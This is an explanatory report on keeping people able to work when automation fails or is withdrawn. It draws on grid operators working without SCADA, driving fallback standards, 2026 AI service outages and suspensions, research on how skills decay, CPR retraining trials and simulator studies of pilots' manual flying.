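# Practising without automation: degraded-mode drills and manual reversion as protection against automation failure

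## What falling back on people means

Automatic systems do much of the routine work of running power grids, flying airliners, keeping patient records and, increasingly, writing software and sorting intelligence. Organisations that depend on these systems need a plan for the hours or weeks when they are down. One plan is to keep people who can do the work by hand and have them practise it, even though they don't need to on a normal day. Navies, grid operators, nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals all do this in some form, but they put very different amounts of effort into it.

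Operators in a grid control room watch the network through an energy management system (EMS), which the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), a utilities' association, describes as their primary tool. The EMS gathers readings in real time, predicts where they are heading and controls equipment. It includes SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), through which operators see and switch remote equipment. *EMS Recovery Strategy*, a note by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a case in which a critical program briefly lost communication and the EMS rebooted all its servers and workstations. Operators could not monitor or control the grid through the system for the 47 minutes the restart took. When such a loss coincides with a blackout, operators work by telephone and on paper. The US federal energy regulator found that some utilities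 appoint "pinners", who mark the state of lines and breakers with coloured pins on a printed diagram (FERC, 2017).

### Degraded mode and the responses to failure

A control room in that condition is working in degraded mode, meaning that part of the normal equipment, data or automation is missing. The EU railway definition, published by the rail agency ERA, covers operation after an unplanned event that prevents normal train services. *Operation and Traffic Management* (2021), a document from EIM, which represents Europe's rail infrastructure managers, says a driver's rule book must state the procedures for normal, degraded and emergency operation. Planners can therefore prepare for degraded mode and give it its own instructions, and it need not be an emergency. The railway definition is limited to unplanned events, but the wider sense of the term also covers working without a system that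 somebody removed on purpose, with months of notice.

An organisation that loses its automation can respond in three broad ways: people take over, a second machine takes over, or the service stops.

Manual reversion is when people take over tasks that automation normally performs. It rarely replaces everything the automation did. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) considers a total loss of EMS and SCADA across several regions for several days, and lists four limits on running a grid with "humans, trucks, telephones". The grid would run less efficiently and less reliably. Staff could not keep it up indefinitely. The company would need the same people for manual work and repairs, and existing procedures may not cover an event of that length.

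A second machine is usually the first protection against automation failure. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, notes in *Situational Awareness During Extreme Loss of Control Center Capabilities* that control centres typically have a primary and a backup installation, or two primaries. It adds that rare events can still affect a centre's functions. The worst are common-cause failures, in which one event disables both a system and its backup.

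A safe stop means halting the service instead of continuing it by hand. The closest standard term is "minimal risk condition", from automated driving. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) uses the definition from the standards body SAE: a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle, to reduce the risk of a crash, when it cannot or should not complete the trip. How safe a stop is depends heavily on the service. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, and a hospital that stops treating patients only moves the danger elsewhere.

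In driving standards, "fallback" means either that a person takes over the driving or that the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, reproduces this international definition. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the choice depends on what the vehicle can do and how far the failure extends. SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and at Level 3 designers assume that a "fallback-ready user" is present. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) describes this user as someone qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to a request to intervene. Designers don't make that assumption at Levels 4 and 5.

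### Three ways of losing automation

In the simplest case, the system stops working. On 3 September 2026 three major AI services, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, failed within the same few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for about 34 minutes, with a second spell of errors later, while some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic's incident lasted just under three hours, according to the status-page timeline in Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026). Users had no warning, but the error messages made the failure hard to miss, and service returned the same day. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted during the outage that single failures are common but a triple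 one is unusual. The overlap mattered most to people who had planned to switch suppliers. Cornelißen points out that programmers working with coding agents lost all three obvious alternatives at once. No common cause has been publicly confirmed.

Automation can also keep running and give wrong output. Grid companies told FERC that when communication with substations fails, operators' displays may remain visible but no longer provide SCADA functions. An operator could then be looking at a picture that no longer matches the network. Nothing warns of this kind of loss, and nobody can predict how long it will last, because it lasts until somebody compares the output with an independent source, such as a colleague reading a meter at the substation. The driving standard requires a fallback-ready user to be receptive to requests from the system and to "evident" failures, which leaves out failures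 that look like normal service. A language model's wrong answer can also read as smoothly as a right one.

The third case is withdrawal, in which a supplier, court, government or the user takes a working system out of service. The amount of notice varies enormously. On 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 in the afternoon. The order barred foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer at once and left its other models running. It promised to restore access as soon as possible but could give no date. Eighteen days later it announced that Fable 5 was widely available again, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported,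 while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes losing a development workflow in the middle of the work. Older Claude models were still available but were much less accurate at the task.

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's products went far more slowly. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift limits on the military use of its models. It meant to finish the removal by the end of August. In early September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration of classified work as nearly complete. Later that month, an appeals court declined to overturn the ban (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026). In October,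 *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using the products, about two months late because Claude was built into several other systems. The department switched to other suppliers' models, so the fallback in this case was another automated system. In a withdrawal, nobody has to notice that something is wrong. The harder job is to find every place where the system was in use, and the withdrawal may be permanent.

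### The five parts of fallback capacity

Manual reversion depends on fallback capacity, which is the skill, staff, tools, information and authority people need to work without the automation. An organisation can have four of these and still be unable to work manually because it lacks the fifth. The eight grid companies in the study by FERC staff, NERC and its regional bodies provide examples of all five.

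When SCADA is unavailable, companies send extra people to substations to read instruments, including crews who normally maintain or build power lines. These crews may have a vehicle, a checklist and clear orders but still be unsure of the instrument panel. After training for work without SCADA, one company decided to give these crews periodic refresher courses.

If a company assigns a named, trained person to each substation, that person may be ill or on holiday when needed. Some companies have found it harder to keep lists of these assignments current than to have several people qualified for the work.

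*Tools.* Backup generators need fuel, and companies sign priority contracts for it. One company warned that the delivery trucks may be stuck in a garage whose doors need electricity to open, which would prevent delivery even with a driver and fuel available.

People who take over from automation need information as well as skill. Power grid control rooms use one program, called a state estimator, to work out the condition of the network, and another to test what would happen if a line or generator failed. Both depend on readings from SCADA. If the readings stop, engineers still know how to use the programs, but the programs have no data to work with. Some companies therefore keep offline models, where engineers enter readings reported by field staff.

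A black start means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside electricity. At one company, the crew of such a plant will start its generators unprompted if word from the control centre is delayed. But the crew doesn't have the authority to connect them to the grid until the transmission operator directs it to, so it may have to wait for a phone call even when the plant is running and fully staffed.

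When operators lose their screens, they pass on both information and authority largely by voice. This may explain how respondents to NATF's limited industry survey ranked eleven capabilities for operating without EMS and SCADA. They put voice communication with people outside the company first and with people inside it second. Monitoring and control of the transmission system came fifth, and sending people to substations came seventh.

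Skill is the part an outside examiner can most easily test in an individual. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out a procedure for certifying how well test drivers of automated cars can take over. Such a certificate does not establish whether the employer has enough of these drivers or has told them when they may intervene.

### Kinds of practice

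American emergency planners recognise seven types of exercise, which CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* divides into discussion-based and operations-based. For manual reversion, it is more useful to classify exercises by how much of the work participants actually do. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through their actions without performing them. In a simulator, they perform the actions on a replica that reproduces the consequences. In a live exercise, they use the real equipment or deliberately leave part of it unused. Many exercises mix these. State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, for example, describes a functional exercise as one that runs in real time, but in which organisers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment.

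The form of an exercise affects which problems it can reveal. Operations-based exercises can identify gaps in resources, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page of the US emergency management agency, because participants actually make the calls and mobilise the people. A crew that goes to fetch fuel while the garage has no power will discover the problem with the garage door, which people round a table will discover only if one of them thinks to ask about it. Simulators normally reproduce the tools that staff need to practise working without. FERC's study team suggested switching off the simulator's remote monitoring and control, and having training staff enter each step that a field crew would have carried out by hand.

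Exercises also differ in what participants know beforehand. In a scripted exercise, they know or can predict the events. In a surprise exercise, they may know that it is coming but not what it will contain, and in a no-notice exercise they don't know the timing either. Organisers nearly always have a script of their own; Tennessee's controllers work from a "Master Scenario Events List" that keeps activity within set boundaries. An exercise is scripted in the sense used here only if participants can foresee what is in the organisers' script. Any of these types can be run as a live drill or a tabletop. Wrong output is especially hard to practise from a known script, because participants who expect a false reading don't have to discover it.

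### Kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot switch off a national grid to see how the staff cope, so the evidence on whether practice works comes from several less direct sources. Theories of memory and skill explain why an unused ability should fade and predict what slows the loss, but they cannot establish how a particular crew will perform. Simulator experiments provide more direct evidence. Researchers can give some people practice and others none, put both groups through the same failure and attribute the difference to the practice, at least when they assign people at random. However, participants know they are in a simulator, and they usually know that something is about to go wrong.

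The records of a training programme can show what an organisation taught, for how long, and when it stopped or resumed, but they may not include any measure of performance. Audits compare plans and training with a standard or with good practice, but the FERC study illustrates their limits. All eight companies, which the study team had chosen partly for their competence, said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or EMS. Most had trained operators for the loss of SCADA in normal operation but had never included it in their restoration exercises. Such findings show only that plans exist and that the companies trust them.

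Exercises can test such trust, but only under conditions the organisers chose and within safe limits. Accident reports describe real failures and real surprise, often minute by minute, but investigators mostly write them about events that went badly, and a crew that recovered smoothly may leave no report. Outcome statistics, such as hospital death rates during computer outages and on ordinary days, measure the harm itself. They need many comparable events, though, and a difference in deaths does not by itself show whether staff lacked skill, colleagues or a working telephone.

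## Theory: why unused skills fade and how often they must be practised

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the standard explanation of why people struggle to take over from machines. It deals mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a plant so that it depends less on its operators, but this makes the operators' remaining contribution more crucial.

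### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires more manual skill than normal running, because something has usually gone wrong by then. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been watching may become a novice again, because timing and the sense of how much to adjust the controls fade without use. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether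 the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong.

Operators need to know how a plant works to diagnose a fault. They recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is doing at the time. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time to build that understanding.

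Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject.

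Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned their skills on manual plants, and that later operators would not have those skills. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies. For manual skill, she cites comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators. These indicate how much skill an operator could lose, but they don't follow operators as their skills fade. She doesn't estimate how fast skills fade, which an organisation needs to know to decide how often to hold drills.

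### Her remedies and her doubts about them

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown (a safe stop) where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. Some failures develop within seconds, as can happen in a pressurised-water reactor, and only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant. In slower failures, well-drilled manual responses can "buy time", but operators need to practise them often on a realistic simulator, and trainers need to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category.

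Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their manual skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and told them to provide simulator practice instead. Operators might have welcomed the idea, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

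A very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Pictures of the control panel are enough to teach trainees to diagnose some faults. Faults that appear only as a change over time require a simulator that reproduces the change.

Her main doubt is how well skills learned in training transfer to different situations. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave, because the fault has never happened. She concludes that training should teach general strategies more than specific responses, and suggests giving trainees rare events that the trainer knows about but they don't.

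She has the same doubt about written procedures, which cannot cover every possibility. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this to safety engineering in general, arguing that training and procedures work only because people adapt what they do to the circumstances. If that is right, a drill that rewards only exact compliance could discourage the improvisation needed in an unfamiliar failure.

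### How fast skills fade

Psychologists have studied retention, which is how much of a trained skill remains after a period without practice, for more than a century. Meta-analyses pool the results of these studies. In the best known, published in 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports that Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss of one standard deviation would take an average trainee down to the level of someone who finished training in the bottom sixth of the group. The estimate for more than a year is weak because it rests on three data points, and about half of all the data came from gaps of a week or less.

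A much larger synthesis by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It includes only skills that involve movement, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month, while speed and scores combining speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. People lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined scores. The tasks differed between these measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that someone out of practice may work at a reasonable pace while making many more mistakes.

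Results vary widely around the averages. In Tatel's dissertation, which analysed nearly the same data, the length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. Only 14 of the 493 gaps lasted more than a year. The same two researchers wrote in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) that there was still no definitive answer to how much skill remains after disuse.

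Tatel also thinks the real losses may be larger than the averages, because people relearn quickly. Many studies report one score for a whole series of attempts, so good later attempts hide a bad first one. Early researchers who experimented on themselves also found that they relearned quickly. Swift, for example, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. He and the others could not immediately match their old performance, but they recovered it faster than they had first learned it.

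How much fast relearning helps with manual reversion depends on how soon the skill is needed. If a supplier withdraws a system for months, staff who once did the work by hand have time to recover the skill. In a resuscitation or a sudden loss of control, the outcome depends on the first attempt, so there is no time to relearn.

### What slows the loss

Thinking skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 synthesis, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mainly cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) cite a similar difference among airline pilots in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Tatel and Ackerman's newer figures exclude tasks without a movement component, so they may understate how fast skills fade for an operator whose main job is to work out what has failed.

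Other differences between tasks are less clear. Tatel found that people retained accuracy better on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks, and better on complex tasks than on simple ones. But the real-world tasks were also more complex, so the two effects are hard to separate. Older reviews held that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. The 1998 synthesis found the opposite, and Tatel found no difference for accuracy.

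*Overlearning* means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. An earlier meta-analysis, which Tatel cites, found that it improved retention moderately, by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed lacked the information needed to judge. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (2005), students who had overlearned geography facts or word definitions recalled far more a week later than students who had not. Most overlearning studies test people within a week, so they provide little evidence about how well it works for someone who waits a year between drills.

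The evidence for practising again later is better. Tatel found that when people had occasional chances to use the skill during the gap, their accuracy declined about 0.06 standard deviations per month more slowly, a large difference compared with the average loss of 0.08. However, this result comes from comparing separate studies, and Tatel found no clear effect on speed.

CPR allows a more direct test, because researchers can assign people to different training schedules and measure their performance on a manikin. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) randomly assigned participants to train every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and analysed results for 167 of them. In each session, participants made up to three two-minute attempts, with feedback and coaching. "Excellent" CPR meant that at least 90% of compressions had the right depth and rate and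 let the chest recoil fully. After a year, 58% of those who trained monthly reached that standard, compared with 26% of those who trained every 3 months, 21% every 6 months and 15% every 12 months.

In that trial, monthly training did much better than training at any other interval, while three-monthly training did only slightly better than six-monthly. This fits with *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025), which found no difference between three and six months and suggested that six months may be enough. Whether it is enough depends on the standard required. For an organisation that needs nearly everyone to perform excellently, neither 21% nor 58% would be sufficient.

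The spacing of the original training also matters. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, gave nursing students four CPR sessions spaced 1, 7, 30 or 90 days apart. Students who trained at 1- or 7-day intervals did better at the end of training, but their chest-compression scores had fallen three or six months later, while scores in the 30- and 90-day groups held steady. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) describe an earlier review in which spacing helped in over 80% of studies of verbal material and of movement skills, but in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as arithmetic. The CPR results may therefore not fully apply to diagnosing faults.

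Oermann's team then gave the students refresher training for a year, either every three months, every six months or on dates that a computer model chose for each person. Students on three-monthly or personal schedules ended with modestly better compressions than the six-monthly group. The model's intervals clustered around its two limits, 7 days and 180 days, which suggests that a single interval for everyone gives some people too little practice and others more than they need. Only 225 of the 475 students finished, mostly because the others graduated, and a manikin manufacturer funded the study.

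*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found no agreed best interval. Monthly or more frequent sessions, some as short as two minutes, generally worked better than less frequent ones, but frequent retraining can lead many people to drop out. There is less evidence for the industrial plants that Bainbridge wrote about. *What should I do now?* reports promising results from two short refresher courses in the chemical industry, with 24 and 45 participants, and notes that the industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

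### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the interval between drills affects a team. Suppose each person has a 0.9 chance of performing correctly straight after training, and this chance halves every 12 months. After *t* months, each person's chance is 0.9 × 2^(−*t*/12). If five people must all succeed, and their successes are independent, the team's chance is that number to the fifth power.

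| Time between drills | One person, just before the next drill | All five, just before the next drill | All five, averaged over the whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.45 | 2% | 17% |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 10% | 28% |
| 3 months | 0.76 | 25% | 39% |
| 1 month | 0.85 | 44% | 51% |

Half-yearly drills raise the individual's chance of success by less than half but make the team about five times as likely to succeed. Both team figures are low, but even on the day of training the team would succeed only 59% of the time. The figures for the moment just before a drill also show the worst case. The last column is a better guide for a failure that could come at any point between drills.

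These results depend mostly on the requirement that all five succeed. If any one of them could do the whole job, the team's chance just before a drill would be 95% with yearly drills and 99% with half-yearly ones. The results also depend on the five succeeding or failing independently. If they all succeeded or failed together, for example because they had learned the same wrong procedure, the team's chance would equal one person's, which is 45% with yearly drills and 64% with half-yearly ones. An organisation may therefore gain more by redesigning the work so that colleagues can cover for each other than by doubling the number of drills.

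The example also assumes that every drill restores people fully to 0.9 and that skill halves at a constant rate. In practice, the loss often slows over time. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students whose average CPR retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. At the example's constant rate, retention would have fallen to 8% after 42 months. The study measured average scores rather than the chance of success, and it was cross-sectional, so it did not follow individuals over time, but these differences do not explain the whole gap. If most of the loss comes early, moving from yearly to half-yearly drills achieves less than the table suggests, and practising every few weeks brings the larger gain, as in the randomised CPR trial.

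Tatel's results provide another check on these numbers. His straight-line fit puts the average loss of accuracy at 0.72 standard deviations after six months and 1.18 after twelve. If 90% of people pass straight after training and scores follow a bell curve of constant width, about 71% would pass after six months and 54% after twelve. A team of five would then succeed 18% of the time after six months and 5% after twelve. Teams that drill every six months would therefore still succeed more often than teams that drill yearly, but by a factor of about four rather than five.

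### Confidence without competence

The main theoretical objection to assuming that a rare drill is better than none is that it may leave people confident but not competent. Because people relearn quickly, someone who fumbles at the start of a session may do well by the end and remember that success. Most of the skill then fades over the following months, while the memory of having done it remains. A crew that knows it is out of practice might call for help or stop the process early, whereas a crew with a recent certificate might press on. Researchers can add to the problem by counting confidence as a benefit in itself. The review of children's CPR, for example, lists rescuers' confidence among the outcomes that improved.

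Macnamara and colleagues offer some support for this. They argue that people who give up a task are more likely to realise that their skill has faded. Experts who carry on with an AI assistant may not notice, because the work still goes well. An annual drill could mislead in a similar way, because the evidence of competence it provides can be months out of date. Their paper is theoretical and concerns AI assistance, so it makes the objection plausible but does not test it.

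A drill that begins with a test, before any coaching, can correct false confidence as well as restore skill. In Oermann's study, students began every session with 60 compressions and 12 ventilations without feedback, and then practised. A score from before practice is closer to the CPR a patient would have received that day. People who do badly find out that they are out of practice, and their employer finds out that the interval between sessions is too long.

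Cold tests seem to work well for CPR, where everyone knows what a correct performance looks like. They are weaker for diagnosis, because nobody can set a test on a fault that nobody has thought of. A high score on familiar faults could also make operators most confident about unforeseen ones, where Bainbridge thought training could help them least. Surprise training tries to reduce this problem by not telling trainees which fault to expect, but trainers can still only use faults they have thought of.

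## Experiments on what pilots forget when automation does the work

Airline pilots rarely stop flying for long, so studies of people who stop practising altogether only partly apply to them. A pilot using the autopilot still watches the instruments and makes decisions. Researchers have used flight simulators to test whether this is enough to maintain the skills needed to fly without automation.

### Four months without practice

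Most later work starts from an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer first reported in 1960 and described again in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971). *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review for NASA, gives the details. After four hours of classes, 26 undergraduates flew the same 50-minute mission in an early flight simulator, one group five times and the other ten. They flew it again after about 121 days without practice.

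The researchers scored each step of a procedure as right or wrong. When the students returned, the five-session group got an extra 20.1% of the steps wrong compared with the end of training, and the ten-session group an extra 16.5%. The researchers also measured how well students controlled the aircraft, by how far they strayed from the correct altitude, airspeed, bank and heading. Some of these scores got significantly worse, but never by enough to matter in operation, and students recovered their old level within two to four sessions.

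The students forgot most on procedural steps that they carried out while not controlling the aircraft, where losses were 28.2% and 20.9% for the two groups. Losses were only 10% to 11% on routine steps that they carried out while flying, perhaps because the state of the aircraft reminded them what came next. Students given twice as much training performed better at every stage, but they still forgot.

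These students had a fixed number of sessions and no standard to reach, though later authors often describe them as trained to proficiency. They were therefore still beginners when they stopped practising completely. Airline pilots, by contrast, are experts who keep working while automation does part of the job.

### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 expert pilots, paid volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. Seven were captains and nine were first officers, and they averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. Each flew a 747-400 simulator into Memphis, where most had never landed. The co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out orders but never pointed out a mistake, so the pilots lacked a safeguard they would have in a real cockpit.

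The researchers first tested control of the aircraft at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the route. At the middle level, pilots moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, which calculates and displays which way to steer. At the lowest level, they flew on "raw data", using only the basic instruments. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying early in their careers. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep their skills sharp, but only two ever switched everything off.

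The table gives the share of assignments on which pilots made an operationally significant error. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The researchers tested the autopilot only on the arrival.

| Error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: more than 10 knots off speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: more than 300 feet off altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
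| Arrival: off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Approach: off the descent path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Missed approach: more than 10 knots off speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: off course | – | 6% | 13% |

Only the difference in speed errors on the missed approach was statistically significant. One sentence in the paper states this difference the wrong way round, but the counts make the direction clear. Casner and colleagues concluded that control skills were largely intact, if rusty. That is fair for steady flight but too favourable for the missed approach, where pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their speed assignments.

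About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when following the flight director and 6.9% when flying on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more did not make more control errors.

### Losing track of the flight

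The pilots did much worse at navigation. A flight management computer normally stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. The researchers had the pilots navigate without it, using conventional radio beacons, which meant tuning in new beacons and following the route leg by leg. All 16 had learned to do this in their initial training, but none practised it even occasionally.

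Fifteen of them could still tune a beacon, and fifteen could fly to one. The trouble started further along:

- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing. Four of them flew at least two nautical miles to one side of it, having failed to set the final course printed on the chart.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.
- Four failed to start a descent to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud. The missed altitudes were off by an average of 4,686 feet.
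- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots evidently remembered how to work the radios, but they often failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

Here, pilots whose thoughts wandered more did make more mistakes. The correlation was 0.56, so one measure accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the other. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots keep their navigation sharp by following what the computer does, while others let their minds drift and lose the skill. With only 16 pilots, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The researchers also measured thoughts and errors in the same sessions, so the inattentive pilots may simply have been careless that day.

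### Noticing a fault and dealing with it

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. The pilot's own altimeter lagged, and later the pilot's heading indicator gave a skewed reading, while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators still worked. In the third failure, every airspeed reading was wrong.

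| | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Flew into the consequence | 75% left their altitude | 38% left their heading | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, perhaps partly because people in an experiment expect trouble. The pilots did less well at responding to the faults. All five who failed to check the other altimeters drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked.

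The false airspeed led 15 of the 16 pilots towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the whole session tended to have more warnings (a correlation of 0.76).

Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures, an idea Casner had explored in a 2013 study of abnormal events.

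Casner and colleagues inferred forgetting from the pilots' strong early training, little recent practice and poor results. They could not measure it directly because they tested each pilot once, with no earlier score for comparison and no group that regularly practised radio navigation. Others have still used the study as a source of decay rates. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) cites it for a 30% decline in cognitive skills over four months, a figure the study does not contain, and uses that figure to calculate how often pilots should train.

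### Studies that found more decay at the controls

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found clearer evidence that pilots with little recent hand-flying practice fly worse by hand. He published the main results with colleagues in 2010. His 66 volunteers flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fare airline and had just passed their annual licence check. In the simulator, they flew with one engine shut down in a shifting crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing and climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated 78% of them as flying to a desirable standard and 22% as flying to a weaker but tolerable one.

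Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach (a correlation of 0.44, after allowing for total hours) and made smaller, gentler control movements. Pilots with long experience of older, less automated aircraft also used the controls more gently in the missed approach, but they did not hold speed or course any better.

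Ebbatson tested 74 measures of performance and found that 12 were significantly related to recent hand-flying. Chance alone would produce about four, so the airspeed result deserves more trust than the weaker ones. The relationships may not mean that practice improved performance, because pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose it more. However, all the pilots had just spent hours in the simulator for the licence check, which may have hidden some loss of skill.

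*Flying the Needles* (2016) compares fleets, which partly avoids the problem that pilots choose how much to practise. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they get little practice whatever their preferences. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual approach on raw data. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

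Pilots may not know how much their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* summarises a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, and about 75% said they practised often, but their average grades were significantly below the US standard for airline pilots.

Much of the disagreement with Casner's findings comes from differences in how hard the flying was and how finely the researchers measured it. Casner tested control skills in a healthy aircraft and counted an error only if it passed a fixed limit. Ebbatson's pilots had lost an engine, and he recorded how much their speed varied, even within limits. Casner also had little chance of detecting a benefit from raw-data practice, because only two of his pilots did any.

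The studies agree more in their detailed results than in their conclusions. Airspeed was a weak point in every study that reported it separately. It was the only control measure on which Mengelkoch's ten-session group got significantly worse, it gave Casner's pilots the most trouble in the missed approach, and it had the strongest link with recent practice in Ebbatson's data. Most likely, pilots' ability to hold an aircraft steady lasts a long time, but their ability to fly it through rapid changes of speed and power fades sooner. They seem to lose more of their ability to keep track of the flight and deal with faults, though the evidence for this comes mainly from 16 volunteers and one type of aircraft.

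### How much pilots fly by hand

Ebbatson's pilots had averaged 25 flights and three hand-flown approaches in the previous month, though some had flown no approaches by hand. When he asked whether operating a highly automated aircraft had affected their manual flying, 77% said it had got worse.

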